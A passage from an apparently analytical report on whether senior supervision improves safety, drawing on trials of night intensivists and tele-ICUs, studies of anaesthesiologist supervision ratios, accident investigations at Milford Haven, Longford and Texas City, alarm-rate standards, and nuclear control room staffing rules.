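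Senior doctors assessed more patients when they were on site. On-site intensivists reported seeing a median of four new patients and two existing ones each night. On telephone nights, the intensivists at home received a median of two calls and the fellows another two. Residents may have been good at choosing which patients to call about, or the additional assessments may have made little difference. The on-site intensivists also did not watch patients continuously and, like the residents, had a room next to the unit to use when no patient needed them.

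Kerlin and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. A unit that already has intensivists during the day may have little room to improve, and well-trained residents who can phone an intensivist may do as well as one at the bedside. A night intensivist also interrupts continuity of care, which could harm some patients and cancel out the benefit to others. Or night intensivists may save some patients, but too few for a trial of this size to detect.

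The last explanation is hard to dismiss, because length of stay is an insensitive measure of how well doctors correct failures. Suppose a night intensivist saved one patient a month by recognising a failing heart an hour sooner. The average stay of the roughly 140 patients admitted that month would hardly change, and the 12 lives saved a year would be well within the trial's margin of error for deaths.

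In a survey by Kerlin and colleagues, most residents who replied said that night intensivists improved the quality of care. But fewer than half of those surveyed replied, and Kerlin and colleagues acknowledge that they worded the questions positively. Residents may also have valued the support for reasons that would not show up in patients' outcomes, such as what they learned from it.

English hospitals provide a broader but less controlled comparison. There, a specialist trainee often covers the unit overnight with an intensivist on call. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no association between the pattern of night cover and deaths after adjustment for risk. Deaths were also unrelated to the number of intensivists per bed and to their average experience. This fits the Pennsylvania result and suggests that, among specialists, more years in the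 job have little measurable effect on a unit's death rate. Averages for whole units could still hide large differences between individual doctors.

### Intensivists by video

Some hospitals have no intensivist to call. In the TELESCOPE trial, Pereira and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 Brazilian intensive care units to hold daily rounds led by a remote intensivist or to continue usual care. On a round, staff go through each patient's condition and agree on a plan. The remote rounds did not shorten patients' stays. Midega, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* that they did not significantly reduce deaths either.

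The remote intensivist in TELESCOPE joined one round each weekday and gave advice that the local doctors could decline. If each round took two hours, the intensivist was involved for ten of the week's 168 hours. The rest of the time, including all weekend, the local team had to notice and treat problems without that help. The telephone weeks in Pennsylvania provided much more senior cover, because the intensivist on call was responsible for the patients and reachable all night. TELESCOPE is therefore evidence against daily remote consultation, but only weak evidence against remote senior oversight in general.

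Midega and colleagues, who include several of the TELESCOPE researchers, studied a similar programme that provided weekday rounds by video to public hospitals treating patients with Covid-19 from April to December 2020. None of the units had a certified intensivist on site every day, so by Wallace's result, an intensivist should help most in units like these. The study followed 1,680 patients in 16 units, and 48% of the patients died in intensive care.

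The researchers calculated each patient's "coverage" by dividing the number of rounds in which the patient was discussed by the number of days spent in intensive care. Among patients with coverage of at least 50%, 46.3% died in intensive care, compared with 50.1% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for the use of ventilators and blood-pressure drugs, among other things, higher coverage was associated with about half the odds of death (odds ratio 0.52, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.99), though the interval only just excludes no effect.

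Patients with high coverage also had shorter stays, with a median of six days against 11. But this result is partly built into the measure, because coverage is the number of rounds divided by the length of stay in days. A patient who had three rounds has 60% coverage after a five-day stay and 30% after a ten-day one, whether or not the rounds helped.

The association with deaths also has problems. Patients with high coverage were less ill at the start. Among patients with first-day records, 33% of those with high coverage needed a ventilator, compared with 46% of those with low coverage. The data also included only patients whom a remote intensivist had discussed at least once, so a person who arrived on Friday evening and died on Sunday would be missing. After adjustment, the units that took part more fully did no better than the others, which counts against the idea that regular contact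 with a specialist taught the local teams lasting habits. Midega and colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

One of those hypotheses is that continuity mattered. The remote intensivist was usually the same person from Monday to Friday, while the local staff often changed daily. If so, the senior doctor contributed partly by remembering the patient from one day to the next. The night intensivists in Pennsylvania could not do this, because each typically worked no more than one night a week.

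More continuous involvement may also help. In a study by Lilly and colleagues (2011), cited by Midega and colleagues, deaths and preventable complications fell after a remote team began taking part in patients' care throughout the day. The study compared a hospital's results before and after it reorganised its intensive care, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

### How many operating rooms one anaesthesiologist can cover

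Researchers have mostly studied whether a senior doctor is present in intensive care, and how many rooms one can supervise in American operating rooms. An anaesthetised patient depends on machines for monitoring and often for breathing, and a trained clinician stays in the room throughout. This clinician is often a nurse anaesthetist, who has specialist training but is not a doctor. An anaesthesiologist, who is a doctor, may supervise several rooms at once. The number of rooms per anaesthesiologist is the supervision ratio, and raising it does not change the number of people at the patient's side.

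Burns, Saager and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, used records of when anaesthesiologists signed in and out of operations at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They calculated the average number of rooms each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering during the operation. For example, an anaesthesiologist who covered two rooms for 12 minutes of a two-hour operation, three for an hour and four for the remaining 48 minutes covered an average of 3.3 rooms.

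The study excluded nights, weekends and holidays, operations in which residents did more than a quarter of the work, and kinds of surgery where the staffing ratio is usually fixed, such as heart surgery and childbirth. The remaining operations were mostly planned ones in which an anaesthesiologist supervised nurse anaesthetists.

Departments tend to give an anaesthesiologist more rooms when the patients are healthier and the operations simpler, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Burns and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each operation was to fall into a given staffing group, based on the patient's age, weight and illnesses, the type and length of the operation, the hospital and several other factors. They then paired operations that had almost the same estimated likelihood but different actual staffing. The resulting groups still differed somewhat in the length of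 operations, the year and the share of operations at teaching hospitals, so the researchers also adjusted for these.

They counted how many patients died within 30 days or had a major complication of the heart, lungs, gut or urinary system, or serious bleeding or infection. The matched data covered 578,815 operations:

| Average number of rooms covered | Operations | Deaths or major complications | After adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
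|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48,555 | 4.88% | 5.48% (5.14–5.83) |
| More than one, up to two | 247,057 | 5.06% | 5.06% (baseline) |
| More than two, up to three | 216,193 | 5.23% | 5.25% (5.09–5.42) |
| More than three, up to four | 67,010 | 5.74% | 5.75% (5.47–6.04) |

Compared with one to two rooms, the odds ratio was 1.04 for two to three rooms (1.01 to 1.08) and 1.15 for three to four (1.09 to 1.21). If covering more rooms caused the whole difference, covering three to four instead of one to two would harm about one additional patient in every 145. The risk rose faster at the top of the range, by 0.2 percentage points at two to three rooms and a further 0.5 at three to four. Similarly, waits in a queue grow faster as supervisors get closer to being fully occupied.

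Most of these events were complications. Deaths followed only 0.45% of operations, so the headline figure is mainly about harm that patients survived.

Matching can balance only the factors that hospitals record. Burns and colleagues could not account for how unstable a patient became during surgery, how far apart the rooms were, or how overloaded the surgeons and other staff were. Such overload could have led the study to overestimate the effect of the ratio. A department may put an anaesthesiologist in charge of four rooms because the whole hospital is busy that day, and patients may then suffer from hurried surgery or short staffing on the wards. The study could also have underestimated the harm if departments still chose healthier patients for the busiest anaesthesiologists in ways the records did not show.

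Patients whose anaesthesiologist had only one room are a less suitable baseline than the one-to-two group. Their operations were unusual, and Burns and colleagues say that these cases may have little relevance to ordinary practice. An anaesthesiologist may have a single room because the patient is in danger, or because the hospital has little surgery that day. The one-room group was also the smallest, while the one-to-two group was the largest and was closer to normal working conditions.

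The choice of baseline affects the conclusion. After adjustment, patients in the single-room group did worse than those in the one-to-two group, and the difference between one room and three to four was not statistically significant. Undivided senior attention is unlikely to harm patients. More probably, doctors could see that some of these patients were at high risk for reasons the database did not record. If so, risk that the matching missed moved the single-room figure by about 0.4 percentage points, more than half the 0.7-point effect for three to four rooms. The same kind of error could have raised or lowered that effect by a similar amount.

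*Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, a summary from the study team's own university, the University of Michigan, states that covering more rooms "led to" more complications. This causal wording is stronger than a matched comparison can support. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, is more careful in the same summary, accepting that an anaesthesiologist can cover four rooms, but only for cases that doctors judge to be safe.

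### When two rooms need the same person

Supervising four rooms is harmless as long as no two need the anaesthesiologist at once. If each room needs help 10% of the time, at random, an anaesthesiologist with two rooms will be needed in both at once 1% of the time. With four rooms, at least two will need help at once about 5% of the time. If six anaesthesiologists shared 24 rooms, still four each, they would run short less than 1% of the time.

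Paoletti and Marty (2007) built a more realistic simulation from data on several French hospitals, with between two and 18 operating rooms. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) reports that the simulated risk that two rooms per anaesthesiologist would be too many at some point ranged from 14% to 87%. The risk was highest in small suites and with short operations, which mean more beginnings and endings. Assigning three rooms to each anaesthesiologist increased the risk markedly, and adding one "floater", an anaesthesiologist with no assigned room, greatly reduced it.

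Epstein and Dexter checked the simulation against a year of records from 24 operating rooms in Philadelphia. They marked the periods when a supervising anaesthesiologist would have to be in the room. Most of these periods were for planned steps, such as starting anaesthesia, placing certain lines and blocks, turning the patient over and removing the breathing tube. The rest were for emergencies, such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes. They counted a supervision lapse on any day when, for at least five minutes, the number of overlapping periods exceeded the number of anaesthesiologists. They assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could help in any room.

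| Rooms per anaesthesiologist | Days with a lapse | Days with a lapse after 8 a.m. | The same, with staff breaks to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| Three | 99% | 14% | 62% |

The real figures agreed well with the simulated ones. For 24 rooms with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms plus a floater, the French model implied lapses on 12% of days. Epstein and Dexter found the same percentage at a very similar ratio.

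Almost all the problems came from a surge in demand each morning, when the day's first operations began together. On nearly every day in the study, the number of simultaneous critical periods peaked by 8 a.m.

A morning surge is predictable, so hospitals can plan for it without employing more senior doctors all day. They can stagger the start times, or bring in extra anaesthesiologists for the first hour and release them afterwards for research or administration. Either approach could make it workable for each anaesthesiologist to supervise three rooms later in the day. But someone has to relieve the staff for lunch, and Epstein and Dexter found that hiring people to do this could cancel out the savings.

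Their count probably overstates the danger to patients. Abouleish and Stead replied in a letter to the journal that hospitals sometimes delay an operation until the anaesthesiologist is free, and that anaesthesiologists cover for one another. The count already allowed for cover, but the option to delay is important. Emergencies made up only about 15% of the critical minutes, and many of the planned steps can wait. Epstein and Dexter put the average critical period for a first operation at 22 minutes, which is roughly how long the second patient would wait if nobody else were available. A late start is expensive and annoys surgeons, but it is much safer than starting without supervision. The remaining danger is that an emergency begins while every anaesthesiologist is busy with something that cannot be interrupted.

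The count also depends on which events are treated as needing a senior doctor. Medicare, the American public insurer, pays for this kind of supervision only if the anaesthesiologist takes part in the most demanding steps, including putting the patient under and waking them. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought an experienced nurse anaesthetist could manage these steps in a simple case if an anaesthesiologist was immediately available. In another letter, Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, criticised the study's method and called parts of the regulations behind it opaque. On the other hand, Epstein and Dexter left out many lesser events that would normally prompt a call, such as an abnormal heart rhythm, and ignored shortages that lasted less than five minutes.

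Clashes of this kind could explain why Burns and colleagues found more complications at higher ratios, but their data cannot confirm it because they averaged the ratio over the whole operation. Two patients who stopped breathing could have the same average of 2.5 rooms even if one patient's anaesthesiologist was at the bedside at that moment and the other's was three rooms away. Burns and colleagues suggest that future studies look at the ratio during the critical steps.

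### Why the trials and the ratio study can both be right

Kerlin and colleagues found no benefit from having a senior doctor nearby rather than at home, while Burns and colleagues found more harm when one covered more operating rooms at once. These results are compatible because the first study varied the doctor's location and the second varied the doctor's workload. In Pennsylvania, the intensivist at home received about two calls a night, so a resident who phoned had a good chance of reaching them. An anaesthesiologist covering four rooms is in the same building as the patients but may be unable to leave one patient to help another. A senior doctor who is free to respond may therefore be more useful for correcting failures than one who is nearby but busy.

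The time available to get help also differs between intensive care and surgery. A resident in Pennsylvania had up to an hour to discuss a new patient, and intensivists can do much of their work, such as making a diagnosis or changing a drug, by telephone. When an anaesthetised patient's airway closes, the people in the room have minutes to act and may need physical help from another skilled clinician. Having a senior doctor on call instead of on site therefore works better in intensive care than in surgery.

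The benefit of adding senior doctors also depends on the existing level of cover. The Pennsylvania unit already had intensivists all day, three residents at night and a nurse for every two patients. Wallace and colleagues found a benefit only where patients did not routinely see an intensivist during the day. However, the Brazilian trial found no benefit from a brief daily consultation, so adding senior input may not always help where cover is low. A hospital that lacks senior doctors may need someone who can take charge when a patient deteriorates, which a weekday video call does not provide.

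The studies also had very different power to detect small effects. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.06% to 5.75%. That is more than 20 times the size of the Pennsylvania trial, which could have missed an effect several times larger.

A more sceptical reading is that the extra senior doctor makes little difference in either setting and that the pattern in the operating rooms comes from busy days and unrecorded risks. The poor results in the single-room group give this reading some support. A trial could test it by randomly assigning days to two or four rooms per anaesthesiologist. It would need more than 34,000 operations, because outcomes for patients who share a day and an anaesthesiologist are not independent. A major American medical centre performs about 100,000 operations a year, according to Burns and colleagues,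 so a few large hospitals could run the trial if they considered four rooms safe enough to test.

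## Chemical plant control rooms at Milford Haven, Longford and Texas City

The evidence on staffing in process plants comes mostly from accident investigations, because no company would randomly assign refineries to smaller control room teams to see whether accidents increased. Investigators can reconstruct a shift almost minute by minute, but they study only the plants where something went wrong. Other plants may have run for decades with equally few people, so an investigation can show how a small team failed but not how much its size raised the risk. Unlike the operators, investigators also know from the start which alarm mattered.

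At the three plants, control room operators watched the process on screens and panels. Field operators worked outside, opening valves and reading gauges.

### Milford Haven, 1994: too many alarms

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

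Liquid was flowing into a vessel but could not get out because a control valve was shut, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British regulator HSE. The control system showed the valve as open. The excess liquid went to the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and filled a drum meant to catch small amounts of liquid. The liquid then overflowed into a corroded pipe, which broke.

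HSE's investigators found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or about one every five seconds for each operator if they shared them equally. The operators did not act on the most important alarm, which warned of a high liquid level in the flare drum. It did not stand out because the system gave high priority to nearly nine in ten of its alarms, including many that were only for information.

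The operators' screens also made it hard to work out the problem without alarms. The screens showed the plant in separate sections, with no overview and no comparison of how much liquid was entering and leaving.

Milford Haven became the standard example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. But HSE's summary also lists as causes poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The flood made the operators' response less effective, but they had been struggling with the unit for hours before the last 11 minutes.

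A third operator would have reduced each person's share to one alarm every seven seconds, which is still too many to handle. An extra person might have helped more earlier in the day by ignoring the alarms, comparing the flows in and out, and ordering a shutdown. HSE did not test this idea, and the person would have needed the knowledge to recognize the problem and the authority to stop production.

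### Longford, 1998: engineers moved off site

Esso's gas plant at Longford supplied most of the natural gas used in the Australian state of Victoria. On 25 September 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil through part of the plant stopped, and operators could not restart them for several hours. Without the oil, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, and its steel became brittle. When a pump restarted, warm oil reached the cold metal and the exchanger broke open. The explosion killed two people and injured eight, and most of the state lost its gas supply for two weeks.

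Clarke (2000) reports in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* that Esso moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne in 1992. It later gave operators more responsibility and reduced the number of supervisors to one on each 12-hour shift. Esso no longer expected supervisors to be in the plant continuously.

The state government appointed a Royal Commission, led by a former High Court judge, to find the cause. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* quotes its conclusions at length. The Commission found that moving the engineers had "a lasting impact on operational practices". Operators no longer learned from everyday conversation with engineers, who lost their close knowledge of the plant. Telephone calls and site visits did not make up for this. Esso had carried out no risk assessment before either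 change, although its own rules required one for the engineers' move.

Esso replied that the engineers' move to Melbourne was irrelevant because they could see current and past readings through a data system, and because the plant manager was an engineer. Neither argument is strong, because the data system stored readings from the plant's computerised controls, which covered only about 30% of the instruments, and the manager was away that day. When the maintenance superintendent telephoned him about a leak, he told the superintendent to ring the production manager in Melbourne, who was out.

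The Commission concluded that the explosion happened because neither the operators nor the supervisors understood the danger of losing the warm oil. Esso had not trained them in it and had no current procedure for it. The Commission did not conclude that the reorganisation caused the explosion. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), which was very hostile to Esso, quotes it as saying that Esso's policies "may have been a contributing factor" insofar as the company had reduced supervision and moved the engineers to save money, but that no more direct causal link could be established.

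Other accounts draw reasonable inferences but are more definite than the Commission was. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) reported the Commission as saying that the disaster "was caused by" reduced supervision, among other things, but the main conclusion it then listed was only that the changes had reduced the amount and quality of supervision. Understanding Society's blog post *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) discusses a book on the accident by Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who was an expert witness at the Commission. According to the post, Hopkins judged the removal of the engineers to be crucial. In a case study for insurers, Lloyd's Market Association (2025) linked the change to centralised engineering with poor plant performance that nobody challenged.

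The timing also complicates the case against moving the engineers. The pumps stopped at about 8:20 a.m. and the exchanger broke at about 12:25 p.m. Melbourne was two hours away by road, so an engineer called at 8:30 could have arrived before the restart, and could have warned against it by telephone much sooner. But an expert on call can help only if someone less expert recognises the need, as in intensive care, and nobody called because nobody on site realised that they had a safety problem. An engineer who worked at the plant might have seen the ice without being called.

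Longford also shows that having senior staff does not guarantee safety. The people running the plant that day had more than 200 years' experience of it between them. A maintenance fitter who had learned about the danger in the Navy did recognise it, and he left the area just before the explosion. A senior production coordinator told the Commission that he knew very cold metal could fracture on impact. He joined the effort late, and a few minutes before the rupture he asked the control room to adjust one temperature controller. The operator misheard the controller's name and left it unchanged.

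### Texas City, 2005: one operator for three units

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a 170-foot tower. Liquid poured out of a vent stack and the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), examines staffing in more detail than either of the earlier inquiries.

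One control room operator ran three process units. BP had assessed this as about 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift when all three were running steadily. The operator was busy about 88% of the time on a normal day, well above the 70% at which Cummings and Mitchell expect performance to suffer. A start-up requires much more manual control, and the Board cited research in which workload more than doubled during upsets. If each unit normally took a third of those 10.5 hours and the start-up doubled the work for one of them, the operator would have had 14 hours of work in a 12-hour shift.

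In 1999, BP cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly a quarter and merged the control room posts for two units into one. In 2001, it built a third unit and assigned it to the same operator. Reviews of both changes recommended a second control room operator during start-ups. Management brought in a second operator only for certain stages, which did not include filling the tower. Five months before the explosion, an experienced supervisor wrote to managers that the three units needed two operators to run safely, particularly during upsets.

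An older document shows that the lack of spare staff was deliberate. In 1994 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, considered saving $22 million to $33 million by cutting staff by 18% at Texas City and another site, to match the leaner companies in its industry. The plan described crews with nobody extra to cover absences or peaks in work such as emergency shutdowns. This left out cover for the most dangerous hours, as Amoco's data later showed that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation.

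BP also had a rule that every start-up should have experienced staff. The shift began with two supervisors, one of whom had 20 years' experience of the unit. That supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and BP sent no replacement. The other supervisor had spent 25 years at a neighbouring chemical plant, had little technical knowledge of this unit and was busy with a different one. Two technicians who knew the unit well were working elsewhere in the refinery for higher pay. The most experienced operator on the crew was training two newcomers and organising contractors, and nobody had clearly made that operator responsible for the start-up.

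The Board concluded that the unit was understaffed for the start-up and lacked effective supervision. Unlike the Longford Commission, it treated staffing as a contributor to the accident, alongside poor training, faulty instruments and fatigue. The control room operator had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour days and lost about an hour and a half of sleep each night. Human Factors 101 uses Texas City as an example of excessive workload and quotes the Board's finding without adding to it.

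More staff might not have prevented the explosion at Texas City. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, it showed about eight feet of liquid when there were 158, and a second operator would have seen the same wrong reading. The backup high-level alarm had failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read.

However, a second operator could have noticed that liquid had been flowing into the tower for three hours while no heavy product left the unit. The flows in and out appeared on different screens, as they had at Milford Haven, so somebody would have had to look for the mismatch, which is easier for a person who is not also running two other units.

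The experienced supervisor's actions weaken this case as an example of what seniority adds. Filling had restarted 56 minutes before the supervisor left. If the level rose steadily between the recorded figures, the tower already held nearly 50 feet of liquid by then. The day before, the same supervisor had told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because there was no time. At 1:11 p.m., the supervisor spoke to the lead operator from outside the refinery and suggested opening a valve to relieve the pressure, but did not identify the cause. Someone with the same experience but no responsibility for the schedule might have acted differently.

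### Limits on alarms per operator

After Milford Haven, industry bodies began to set limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British-based group of industrial companies, published its guide, known as EEMUA 191, in 1999. It gives separate figures for normal running and for the ten minutes after a major upset:

| Situation | Alarms per operator | EEMUA's judgement |
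|---|---|---|
| Normal running | More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Normal running | One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| Normal running | One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| First ten minutes of an upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| First ten minutes of an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
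| First ten minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

The American standard, ISA 18.2, came out in 2009 and was revised in 2016. Its targets are similar. About six alarms an hour is likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage over time. The standard defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that an operator spend less than 1% of the time in one. It also recommends giving only about 5% of alarms high priority, a far smaller share than at Milford Haven.

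Each operator at Milford Haven received about 125 alarms in ten minutes, which falls in EEMUA's worst category. One Longford operator told the Commission about a 12-hour shift with 8,500 alarms, or about 118 every ten minutes. Alarm rates in the Philadelphia children's hospital were much lower, but a nurse with two monitored children still received alarms at about seven times the rate EEMUA considers very likely to be acceptable.

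The alarm limits apply to each operator, so a company can meet them by hiring more operators or by having fewer alarms. Hiring works when alarms modestly exceed the limit in normal running. It cannot work for an alarm flood, because Milford Haven would have needed 25 operators to reduce the load to ten alarms per person in ten minutes. Each would have seen a small part of the problem and would have had to talk to the others to understand the rest. The practical remedies are to remove alarms that require no action, suppress those that follow from an earlier one, and make the few critical ones look different.

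Ten alarms in ten minutes is a plausible limit for one person, since they fill the whole period if each takes a minute to understand and deal with. But the limit cannot suit every upset, because one difficult alarm may take the full ten minutes and a dozen simple ones may take only two. EEMUA's figures came largely from industrial experience, including a survey of control rooms that HSE had commissioned. EEMUA did not derive them by comparing accident rates at plants above and below the limits.

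Averages can also hide dangerous alarm floods. A plant that spends less than 1% of its time in a flood can still have about seven hours of floods a month, and the critical flood at Milford Haven lasted minutes. Limiting alarm rates also does not help when an alarm fails to sound. At Texas City, the working high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., when the night crew deliberately filled the tower above its limit, and the backup alarm did not sound. Fewer alarms would not have given operators the missing information.

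Severe alarm floods still happen long after the standards appeared. In September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2024). *U.S. Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2024) reports that more than 3,700 alarms sounded in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 51 every ten minutes. The Board found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the control room operators, causing delays and errors in their response to critical alarms. This supports the reasoning behind the limits, but also shows that publishing limits does not ensure that plants meet them. The Board also found that the refinery should have stopped the process sooner, as Milford Haven should have.

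### Testing a team against an emergency

HSE's 2001 staffing method directly tests whether operators can fix what is wrong, whereas an alarm limit indicates only whether they can keep up with the alarms. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) describes how the method works.

A group that includes the plant's operators first chooses a range of emergencies, from small upsets that could become unsafe to disasters that would affect people outside the site. For each one, the group works through eight decision trees to establish whether the people on shift could detect the problem, diagnose it and return the plant to a safe state in time. The trees rest on six principles:

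- Skilled operators supervise the process continuously.
- They have few distractions that could make them miss an alarm.
- The information they need is accessible, correct and understandable.
- Communication between the control room and the field is reliable.
- Anyone whose help they need can arrive in time.
- They can concentrate on making the plant safe.

Suppose a plant has one control room operator and one field operator at night, with a supervisor in an office nearby. At 2:00 a.m., the outlet valve of a vessel sticks shut, although the screen shows it as open. The vessel will overflow at 2:20. A high-level alarm sounds at 2:08, and the control room operator normally notices it within two minutes. The operator cannot tell from the screen what is wrong, so the field operator walks five minutes to the valve and spends another minute checking it. They then need two minutes to stop the flow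 into the vessel.

| | Normal night | Field operator ten minutes away | Alarm flood delays detection | Operator stops the flow first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 2:08 | 2:08 | 2:08 | 2:08 |
| Control room operator notices | 2:10 | 2:10 | 2:14 | 2:10 |
| Field operator reaches the valve | 2:15 | 2:20 | 2:19 | Not needed yet |
| They know the valve is shut | 2:16 | 2:21 | 2:20 | Not needed yet |
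| Flow stops | 2:18 | 2:23 | 2:22 | 2:12 |
| Result | Safe by two minutes | Overflows | Overflows | Safe by eight minutes |

On a normal night the team succeeds with two minutes to spare. It fails if the field operator is helping at another unit, or if a flood of other alarms delays the control room operator by four minutes. In either case the group would have to change something. A second field operator who always stayed within five minutes' walk of the valve would solve the first problem, but the second would need someone less than three minutes away. An engineer on call at home would arrive too late for either, but might guess that the valve was shut if they answered the telephone at once.

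The cheapest solution is to let the operator stop the flow before anyone knows the cause. This removes diagnosis from the critical 12 minutes and gives a margin of eight minutes with no extra staff. But the operator must be willing to halt production at 2 a.m. because of one alarm, which may be false. If operators have been criticised for unnecessary shutdowns, the supervisor may have to decide, and the table should then include the time needed to find the supervisor. A reliable automatic shutdown would remove the need for anyone to make this decision.

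The second part of the method assesses conditions like these on 11 "ladders", scales from poor to good practice in areas such as fatigue, training, managing organisational change and operators' willingness to act in an emergency. An employer who failed the timed test would fix that failure first, because good training records cannot compensate for a team that has no time to respond.

The method lists which emergencies a given team can and cannot handle. It can pass a team that would fail if two of those emergencies happened together. Its times are estimates by people who know they are being assessed, so a group that wants to keep its current staffing, or get more, could shift a two-minute margin either way without anyone lying.

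Conlin and O'Meara tried to test the method on Longford. They used staff testimony to the Royal Commission and concluded that the plant satisfied none of the six principles. For example, on the morning of the accident the control room operator was also helping to test alarms at a pumping station 80 kilometres away and to shut down equipment unrelated to the problem. When the operator called for help, the field operator was ten minutes away, which was too long.

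This is weak evidence that the method can predict accidents. Conlin helped to write the method, and both researchers already knew the outcome. The Commission had looked for what went wrong, so its evidence would make almost any plant look bad. The researchers write that Longford failed every ladder, although they found no evidence for the two fatigue ladders. They could not time any emergency from start to finish, which is the central part of the method, and used the six principles as a checklist instead. They report that many hazardous sites have used the method, and Human Factors 101 adds that it let HSE's inspectors apply consistent standards. Neither source compares accidents at sites that used the method with accidents at sites that did not.

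The method also depends on someone thinking of the right emergency. Esso had never completed a full hazard study of the Longford plant, and its operators saw the loss of warm oil as a production problem. A group of operators alone would therefore probably have left it off the list. Conlin and O'Meara note that Esso's risk engineers had studied at least two failures that could make the plant's steel dangerously cold. The engineers had not involved the operators or passed on the results.

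## Nuclear control rooms from Three Mile Island to NuScale

Federal law sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift at American nuclear power stations and how many of them must be senior, whereas chemical companies largely decide their own control room staffing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened the nuclear rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Designers of more automated reactors have since asked for smaller crews.

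### What the operators misread at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel still gave off heat. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape.

A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit and pushing water into the tank. The operators thought the circuit was too full and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically.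 About half the core melted, although little radioactive material escaped.

The operators also faced more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, but their main problem was a wrong diagnosis that fitted the readings they trusted. More people with the same training might well have made the same mistake. The leak continued for over two hours, until staff closed a backup valve soon after a supervisor for the next shift arrived.

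### An engineer on every shift

Studies of the Three Mile Island accident concluded that shift crews needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal conditions. As a quick remedy, the NRC required every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. The advisor needed an engineering degree or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. In an emergency, the advisor would assess what was happening and advise the shift supervisor.

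The NRC intended a separate advisor to be a temporary measure while plants improved their training and control rooms. According to the NRC's account, published by the small-reactor designer NuScale (2021), in 1985 the agency let plants choose between a separate advisor and a senior operator who also held the advisor's qualifications, and said it preferred the second option. NRC's *Issue 175* notes that a 1986 letter encouraged plants to combine the posts.

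A combined post saves a salary and gives the advisor operating experience. However, a person directing the response to an accident cannot easily stand back and question it. The NRC still valued that independence in 1989, when it called the advisor a worthwhile addition to the crew. By 1993, plants had better training and new emergency procedures that told operators how to respond to symptoms without first identifying the cause, but the NRC's staff still thought an advisor was needed.

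### The minimum crew

The NRC published its staffing rule in July 1983, and the rule took effect in January 1984, according to the NRC's *Task HF1*. It mostly made existing requirements permanent. *Task I.A Operating Personnel* says that the NRC had already imposed most of the changes through individual plants' licences and expected the rule to have little effect on plant owners.

The rule, known as 10 CFR 50.54(m), contains a table of minimum crews. With every reactor on the site running, each shift needs:

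| Reactors on site | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two | One | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two | Two | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three | Two | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Three | Three | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If every reactor is shut down, the minimum falls to one senior operator plus one operator per reactor. In the table, a second reactor in the same control room adds only one person to the crew, so the reactors can share some staff. Senior operators still make up at least three-eighths of every crew listed here.

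NRC's *Conditions of licenses* also requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licensed person to be at the controls of each fuelled reactor. When staff move fuel in the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties. Barring other duties protects the supervisor's attention, which a minimum headcount alone cannot do.

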